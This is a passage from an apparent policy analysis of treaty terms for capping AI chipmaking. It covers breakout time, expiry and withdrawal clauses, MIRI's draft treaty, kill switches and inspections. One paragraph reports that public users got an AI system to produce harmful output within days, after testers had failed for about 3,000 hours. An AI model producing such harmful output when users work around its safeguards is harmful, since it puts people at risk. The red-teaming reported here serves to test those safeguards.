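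A cap on AI chips would create the same opportunity for outsiders by raising prices. Any country outside the agreement could profit from building fabs if it had access to the essential equipment. Companies could not build fabs quickly today because so few suppliers make that equipment. But a permanent cap would give them decades to try, and high chip prices would pay for the effort.

### What did governments and laboratories say in 2026?

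In September 2026 the heads of leading American AI laboratories called publicly for slower AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

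None of those steps, as ANI describes them, would limit chip production. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November also concerned model capabilities rather than the number of chips. Both laboratories need far more computing power to serve their customers even if they train new models more slowly, so they can support a pause in training and still oppose a cap on chips. At the end of October, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, and its future shareholders will presumably expect it to keep growing.

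The US government preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Nvidia, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is not legally enforceable. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. A few days earlier, Axios had reported that the United States and China would open a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. Those talks could eventually cover chips, but neither government has announced that they will include chip production.

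The only proposals to limit chipmaking itself, such as the "hardwired pause" and MIRI's draft, still came from researchers outside government.

The calls for restraint had little visible effect on spending. Fitzgerald found that Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion in October. Microsoft cut its plans by the same amount, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. eToro analyst Zavier Wong warned of a risk to chipmakers' sales, telling AFP that they would quickly feel any slowdown in the development of new models, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). TSMC left its investment plans for the year unchanged at $60 billion to $64 billion, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports.

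### The case for a permanent cap

A permanent cap on chip production need not stop growth in computing power right away. If factories kept making 13 million H100-equivalents a year, as in 2025, and each chip lasted five years, the world's stock would level off at about 65 million, more than three times the stock at the end of 2025. Companies could keep expanding their services for several years under such a cap. They could also replace old chips with ones that use less electricity, and better software would let them do more with the same hardware.

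This makes a freeze easier to agree on but less safe. A stock of 65 million chips is 65 times the million-chip target used in the earlier examples, so a cap would have to be far stricter than a freeze to lengthen breakout time.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could hold together because so few companies make the essential parts. Countries outside it could not buy new chips, and their old ones would gradually fail. Countries that joined could use the coalition's supervised data centres for socially beneficial AI, and richer members would help pay for monitoring. The team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents for dealing with states that pursue a banned technology.

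The offer of shared data centres would appeal most to countries with no chip industry, since they would give up little. It would appeal less to China, which could lose access in a dispute and has already seen how quickly American export controls can cut off a foreign supplier. MIRI's team calls the United States and China necessary members but expects smaller states to need more persuasion, because monitoring would cost them more relative to their economies. On chipmaking, it seems more likely that the United States and China would need more persuasion than smaller states.

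The best reason to think a permanent cap is possible is that governments might agree to one out of fear. The $430 billion of lost orders in 2027 would be less than half a percent of the world's yearly output, and governments already spend several times as much on their armed forces. If leaders believed that unrestricted chipmaking carried even a 1 percent risk of human extinction, they could easily justify the cost. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent in 1995 after most governments had concluded that more nuclear-armed states would make everyone less safe. But those governments had seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city. To agree to a chip cap, they would have to act on a danger that many of their own advisers dispute.

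### The case against one

A permanent cap would cost more each year. SK Hynix expects the market for AI data-centre equipment to grow by about 40 percent a year until 2030, when it would be almost four times its 2026 size. If that forecast is right, a cap set at the 2026 level would block nearly three-quarters of the market by then. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't face a similar rising cost, because most had no growing commercial use for nuclear weapons.

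The losers would also be easier to organise than the winners, because a few rich companies would lose sales they had already forecast, while everyone else would gain a reduction in risk that nobody could measure. MIRI's team expects companies to lobby against joining, especially if rivals in other countries face no limits. It proposes banning imports of AI services from those countries, which would reduce the problem but start new trade disputes.

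Governments would have trouble writing a permanent definition of an AI chip. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China partly by how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to be sold legally, and the United States government had to change the rule a year later to cover it. A treaty would need similar corrections for as long as it lasted, and each one would need the agreement of countries with opposing interests.

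Rules with no end date can also weaken in practice. Steinfeld reports that American officials approved 71 percent of the applications they reviewed in 2022 for licences to export controlled goods to China. Many of those sales may have been harmless, but the figure shows how much a rule's effect depends on the people who grant exceptions. A government that regretted a permanent cap might ask for more exceptions each year instead of openly leaving the agreement.

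States have been more willing to give up a weapon permanently than to give up the industry behind it. Iran promised never to build a bomb but refused permanent limits on enrichment. Chipmaking is worth far more to China, Taiwan and South Korea than enrichment is to Iran. Governments might therefore agree to a permanent ban on certain AI training, with permanent inspections, but insist that any limit on fabs expire or come up for review.

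On the evidence from 2026, a permanent worldwide cap on chipmaking capacity is very unlikely. China would not accept a low share forever, the United States would not let China catch up, and neither government is discussing production limits. A serious AI accident could change their minds quickly. A collapse in demand could help too, because companies would resist a cap less if they were already cancelling orders. But it would also leave fabs with idle production lines, and governments would have to choose between paying to dismantle them and accepting a shorter breakout time.

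## Which treaty terms would protect breakout time at expiry?

If governments insist that limits on fabs end some day, negotiators can still decide how the limits end. A single date known in advance is the easiest to prepare for. In the running example, a state that orders its machines two years early can cut its breakout time from 30 months to 7.5 within a year of expiry.

The simplest fix is to ban advance orders as well as installations, which would keep breakout time at 30 months for another two years. However, a chipmaker could still agree informally with ASML on a place in the queue, and the ban would not affect a country that made its own machines. Stronger terms would replace the expiry date with a condition, penalize withdrawal, or loosen the limits gradually.

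### Seven ways to decide when a limit ends

In the July 2026 workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich compares conditions for relaxing an AI agreement. He assumes that NATO's members and China have capped the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, and that they raise the cap in steps. He also assumes that some weaker countries stay outside the agreement and that no member can switch off another's chips.

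The paper is about limits on training, so applying it to fabs is an inference. If members raised a training cap too soon, they could lower it overnight, but they could not remove a newly built fab that quickly, so relaxing a fab limit by mistake would do more harm.

Finke judges each condition by four criteria, which he tentatively ranks in this order:

- accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to game it;
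- preservation of sovereignty: whether a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out;
- verifiability: whether all members can tell, from evidence they trust, that the condition holds;
- precedent: whether similar terms have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
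| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members agree later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements and are not entirely consistent. Finke rates an agreement with no relaxation condition low for precedent in his text but medium in his table.

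A fixed expiry date does badly on the criterion he ranks first, because reaching it doesn't show that AI has become safer. It also rewards early preparation, as he warns, and gives lobbyists a deadline to organise around. If machines took two years to arrive, chipmakers under a five-year limit would start preparing around year three.

Only progress in preparedness gets a high rating for accuracy. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. It is hard to write a test for this. Members could ask a council of experts how likely human extinction is over the next 25 years with and without the limits, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent handing over the decision.

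Narrower tests can give misleading results. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened a system to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had lifted a fab limit after the first result would have allowed years of construction because of a misleading test.

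The other conditions are easier to manipulate. If the limits ended after a period without AI incidents, a member that wanted to keep them could stage an incident. A quiet period under the limits would also be weak evidence of what would happen without them. One database that Finke cites lists 370 incidents for 2025, so a condition that allowed no incidents at all might never be met. If the condition were a joint global AI project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep everyone's limits in force by refusing to join.

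### Five years, then perhaps two more

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing the agreement. The members would have to accept these conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree by the end of year five, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

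Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed its members to research. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later with binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Finke reverses this order, so the limits come first and members later work out how to end them. This makes sense when nobody yet knows what adequate safety would look like.

For fabs, the weak point is that an extension needs the members' consent. A state that wanted to expand could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. If the state in the example ordered machines at the end of year three, its breakout time would be 7.5 months by the end of year six. The possible extension would make those orders riskier, because the company would not know whether it could install the machines in year five or year seven, but a government could cover the deposit.

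Finke suggests that if unanimity looked unlikely, a smaller group of members could decide. That would remove the veto, though a country outside the group would have less reason to sign.

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Suppose a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre for those chips. The fastest large AI data centre took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider finished. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

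This notice period protects the member that leaves, but breakout margin depends on how long the remaining members need to respond. A departing state that already had fabs for 10,000 wafers a month could make a million chips in 7.5 months. With four months' notice, the others would have 11.5 months from the first warning, and with a year's notice they would have 19.5. If an effective response took a year, only the year's notice would give them enough time. If the agreement counted only finished chips, the state could cut either figure by up to five months by filling its production lines before it left. A state that planned a secret breakout would not give notice.

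### MIRI's price for leaving

MIRI's draft treaty of September 2025 has no end date, so it avoids the problem of expiry, but governments would have to be persuaded to sign something permanent. Scher and colleagues list achievements that might justify lifting the restrictions, including a monitored global project and several years of success in making AI systems safe, but the draft's article on duration does not mention these achievements. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but any amendment would need consensus on the Executive Council.

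Under Finke's plan, a member that wants the limits to end can block an extension, whereas under MIRI's later version, the United States or China can keep the limits in place by blocking any relaxation.

MIRI's treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a member leave on the usual ground that its supreme interests are at risk. Article XV requires 12 months' notice. Unlike ordinary withdrawal clauses, it also requires the departing state, during that year, to hand over its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. Inspectors would supervise the work.

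The November 2025 version keeps these terms, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still describes them as a "process for orderly withdrawal". A state that withdrew could still face what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware, if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence.

If the state in the example complied, it would leave the agreement with no fab and no large AI clusters. To get back to 1,000 wafers a month, it would have to wait two years for machines, and it would lose about six months' worth of output while production built up. Its breakout time would be around five years, twice what it was before, even if suppliers agreed to sell to it.

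A state that was leaving in order to build superintelligence would almost certainly not obey a requirement to give up its machines, because that is when it would most want them. If it kept them, its breakout time would still be 30 months. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work, citing North Korea, which continued its nuclear programme after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite UN sanctions.

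Compliance would depend on whether the threat of force was believable. It might be believable against a small country, but much less so against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons. The coalition that MIRI expects to restrain outsiders would also be weaker if a state with its own fabs left, because that state would take part of the chip supply with it.

A state with peaceful reasons for leaving might be willing to comply, but Taiwan or South Korea would lose much of its chip industry by doing so, not only the part that makes AI chips. Either might foresee this and refuse to join.

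The clause would still be useful if a state ignored it. Under MIRI's terms, a departing state that kept its machines would be visibly breaking a clear rule, and the other states would have up to a year to act before its withdrawal took effect. Iran, by contrast, could have expanded lawfully once the JCPOA's limits expired.

Scher and colleagues also describe measures that would not need the departing state's help:

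- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's AI clusters.
- New chips could carry locks that stop them from working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.
- Members could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it if the owner left.

The first two terms would work well against existing chips. If the state had 500,000 chips, disabling them would restore its breakout time from 17.5 months to 30. The terms would be less effective against new production, because a government that controlled its own fabs could make chips without the locks. Each side would also worry that the other might use the switches in an unrelated crisis.

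### A floor under breakout time

Negotiators could write a *breakout-time floor* into the agreement in place of an end date. Members could then loosen their caps only while their estimated breakout time stayed above a set number of months, and could not simply wait for the caps to expire.

In the example, each floor implies a maximum capacity:

| Floor | Wafer starts per month allowed |
|---|---|
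| 36 months | 806 |
| 30 months | 1,000 |
| 24 months | 1,316 |
| 18 months | 1,923 |
| 12 months | 3,571 |

A 30-month floor on breakout time would have the same effect as a permanent cap, because the state could not expand its chipmaking capacity at all. A 24-month floor would allow capacity to grow by about a third, and a 12-month floor would allow more than threefold growth. So a floor gives a government more room to expand than a permanent cap only if the floor is lower than the present breakout time.

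American politicians tried to set a minimum breakout time for Iran after the nuclear deal was made. In October 2017 Senator Bob Corker published a plan under which US sanctions would return automatically if Iran's breakout time dropped below a year. Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Draft bill seeks new Iran hoops* (2017) reported that a draft bill would have made the deal's main enrichment limits effectively permanent. It would have had this effect because Iran's breakout time under those limits was already 12 months, and almost any expansion would have shortened it.

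The Arms Control Association's *Trump Sets U.S. Up to Violate Iran Deal* pointed out that the plan would have restored sanctions on Iran for expansion that the deal allowed. Its *Trump's "Decertification" Decision Sets Washington Up to Violate the Nuclear Deal* called the plan a unilateral renegotiation. Congress never passed the plan. A chip agreement would have to include any minimum breakout time from the start.

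In September 2026 an advocate of an AI pause suggested applying the idea to AI itself. Governments would keep any rogue developer at least two to three years away from AI that could improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. The long target allows for error. If governments estimated three years and the true figure were a third of that, they would still have a year to respond. The same error would reduce the 30 months in the example to ten.

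The authority in charge could also tighten the proposal's limits. If somebody published a much better training method, it could order developers to delete their most capable models, or it could lower the number of chips each developer could hold. Stricter limits on chips could allow looser limits on model capability, and vice versa. The proposal's author believed that self-improving AI was one or two years away at the current pace, so governments would have to undo some existing progress before a floor of two to three years could take effect.

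This adjustability is necessary because breakout time can fall without anyone building a fab. If a new method reduced the number of chips needed by 20 percent, the state's breakout time would drop from 30 months to 25, and it would have to idle a fifth of its production to restore it. Larger improvements have happened. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 7.2. An improvement of that size would cut breakout time from 30 months to about 8.5, and the state would have to shut more than four-fifths of its capacity to get back above a 24-month floor.

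Governments would find it much easier to let companies expand than to order them to close fabs they had paid for. An adjustable floor on breakout time might therefore lead to expansions but not closures, unless the agreement settled compensation in advance. The floor could also become impossible to meet, because once a state had more usable chips than it needed for a breakout, closing fabs would not restore it.

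### Who would agree on the estimate?

Inspectors could count machines, wafers and packaging lines fairly well. Governments would find it hardest to agree on how many chips a breakout requires, since AI companies hold the best evidence and keep their training methods secret. A government that wanted to expand would argue for a high number, and its rival would argue for a low one. Even for Iran, where everyone agreed on how much uranium a bomb required, estimates of breakout time in year 13 of the nuclear deal ranged from ten weeks to over a year.

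The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, rejects the approach more broadly. It argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over computing power, fabs and talent. It also thinks China would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to catch up. This is a good objection to treating breakout time as a precise measurement, but a weaker one to limiting fabs, which are among the few parts of that competition that inspectors can count.

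The rule for handling disagreement would matter as much as the formula. If the United States and China each produced an estimate, either could freeze the caps with a pessimistic one if the lower estimate counted, or loosen them with an optimistic one if the higher counted. MIRI's draft lets its technical staff change certain definitions and methods unless the Council vetoes the change. As a possible compromise, a floor could similarly let the inspectors' estimate stand unless both countries rejected it, although the countries would then dispute who appointed the inspectors.

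The inspectors might also lack information. Scher and colleagues propose giving them access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's order, but the Council can only give that order by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block a search of its own territory and keep a hidden fab out of the estimate.

A common floor would also reopen the argument about national shares. Under a 12-month floor, each country could make about 143,000 H100-equivalents a month, which is more than three times Huawei's estimated output in 2025 but only about an eighth of the world's. China could expand, while the countries that supply American companies would have to cut back. The United States already owns so many chips that it would fail any floor based on a million-chip target unless kill switches or some other measure put those chips out of its government's reach.

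### Loosening in steps

Negotiators could keep a timetable but loosen the limits over many years. The size of each step matters because equal increases in capacity don't shorten breakout time equally. If the tool cap rose each year by 1,000 wafers a month, the first increase would cut breakout time by 12.5 months, more than half of the total loss, and the ninth would cut it by about a week.

A better timetable would shorten breakout time by the same amount at each step. Caps of 1,250, 1,667, 2,500 and 5,000 wafers a month would give breakout times of 25, 20, 15 and 10 months. If the steps were two years apart, breakout time would fall to 10 months six years after the first cap took effect. Other governments could use those years to improve detection and speed up their response. Fearon and Powell's argument about shifting power implies that a gradual change would also give them less reason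 to act suddenly before a deadline.

The cap on output should also end before the cap on tools, so that the state cannot fill its fabs with idle machines while output is still limited.

Automatic steps are easy to exploit, because a state could accept the early increases and then leave with the extra machines before it had to meet any further obligations. If each step needed a vote, a rival could block the first one and halt the timetable, and a government that had signed expecting growth would feel cheated. A compromise would be to let each step happen unless inspectors reported an unresolved violation.

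### Renewal by default

An agreement can also continue until a member acts to end it, as the Washington Naval Treaty did. A company could not count on the limits expiring, so it would risk more money by ordering early. But one member could still end the limits for everyone, as Japan did in 1934.

The naval treaty's two-year notice period would be awkward for a tool cap because ASML's waiting list is also two years long. If companies could order machines on the day a member gave notice, the machines would arrive as the cap ended, and half a year later breakout time would be 9.5 months. If companies could order only after the cap ended, breakout time would stay at 30 months for four years after the notice, so the ban on early orders would add as much time as the notice period itself.

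Members could let a majority decide on renewal, as the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995, so that no single state could end the limits. China would probably refuse this rule, since the other countries that matter most to chipmaking are the United States and its partners.

### Inspectors who stay after the caps end

As in Iran's case, continued monitoring would help other states detect a breakout but would not slow it down. After a tenfold expansion, other governments would have about seven months to respond if inspectors noticed a breakout within days.

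Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty, which allowed inspections of former missile plants for 13 years, as a precedent for monitoring factories. It is a poor precedent for the order in which terms should expire, because inspections ended in 2001 and the missile ban lasted until 2019, so the ban went uninspected for 18 years. A chip agreement would need inspections to outlast the limits, as they would have under parts of the JCPOA.

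INF inspectors could stay at the gate and weigh the trucks, or X-ray some of them, because a missile is large. A truck of AI chips looks much like a truck of phone chips, so inspectors for a chip agreement would need cameras and seals inside the fabs. That is closer to the methods of the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world.

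Monitoring would cost chipmakers far less than a cap, though they would object that inspectors might leak trade secrets. Iran accepted permanent inspections while refusing permanent limits. A government planning a breakout could expel the inspectors, but that would alert everyone, so a more careful government would restrict their access gradually, with a plausible excuse each time. The agreement should therefore say how much lost access counts as a violation.

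### More time after a violation

In 2026 the United States demanded that Iranian violations lengthen the halt on enrichment, and a chipmaking treaty could easily copy that term. Suppose the state secretly installed machines for another 1,000 wafers a month, which cut its breakout time to 17.5 months, and inspectors found them in year eight. A two-year extension that left the machines in place would let the state keep its shorter breakout time. The extension should therefore start only after the state has removed them.

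Under MIRI's draft, a member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

An automatic extension would avoid that veto, much as snapback did for UN sanctions. But it would also tempt a rival to report trivial violations to prolong the limits. It would help to let only inspectors trigger the extension and to base its length on how much the violation had shortened breakout time. In this case, the extension would last 12.5 months.

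### The alternatives compared

The table applies each term to a ten-year tool cap and a state that wants to expand tenfold. It assumes that the state has no usable stock, that training methods do not improve, and that the state may order machines early unless otherwise noted.

| Term | Breakout time at the end of year 11 | How a party could get round it or block it |
|---|---|---|
| Single end date | 7.5 months | Order machines in year eight |
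| End date with no early orders | 30 months | Make its own machines |
| Renewal by default, with two years' notice | 30 months, or 7.5 if a member gave notice in year eight | Give notice |
| Steps of five months | 25 months | Take the first increases, then leave |
| 24-month floor | At least 24 months | Dispute the estimate |
| Continued monitoring | 7.5 months, with faster detection | Restrict inspectors' access |
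| Two-year extension after a violation | 30 months | Veto or deny the finding |
| Removal of equipment before exit | About 60 months after leaving, or 30 if the state disobeyed | Keep the machines |

A ban on early orders looks like the best trade-off. It places little burden on chipmakers while the cap is in force, and ASML can refuse an order without the cooperation of the state that wants to expand. Removing equipment would protect far more breakout time, but only if a government that had decided to leave the agreement agreed to dismantle its own fabs.

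Several of these terms would work better together. Members could ban early orders, loosen the tool cap in steps of equal time and keep inspectors in the fabs after the last step. China might accept this more readily than a permanent cap because it would know when it could grow. But if China expected its own lithography machines to be ready by then, it would have little reason to accept the ban on early orders, and the United States would have little reason to rely on the ban.
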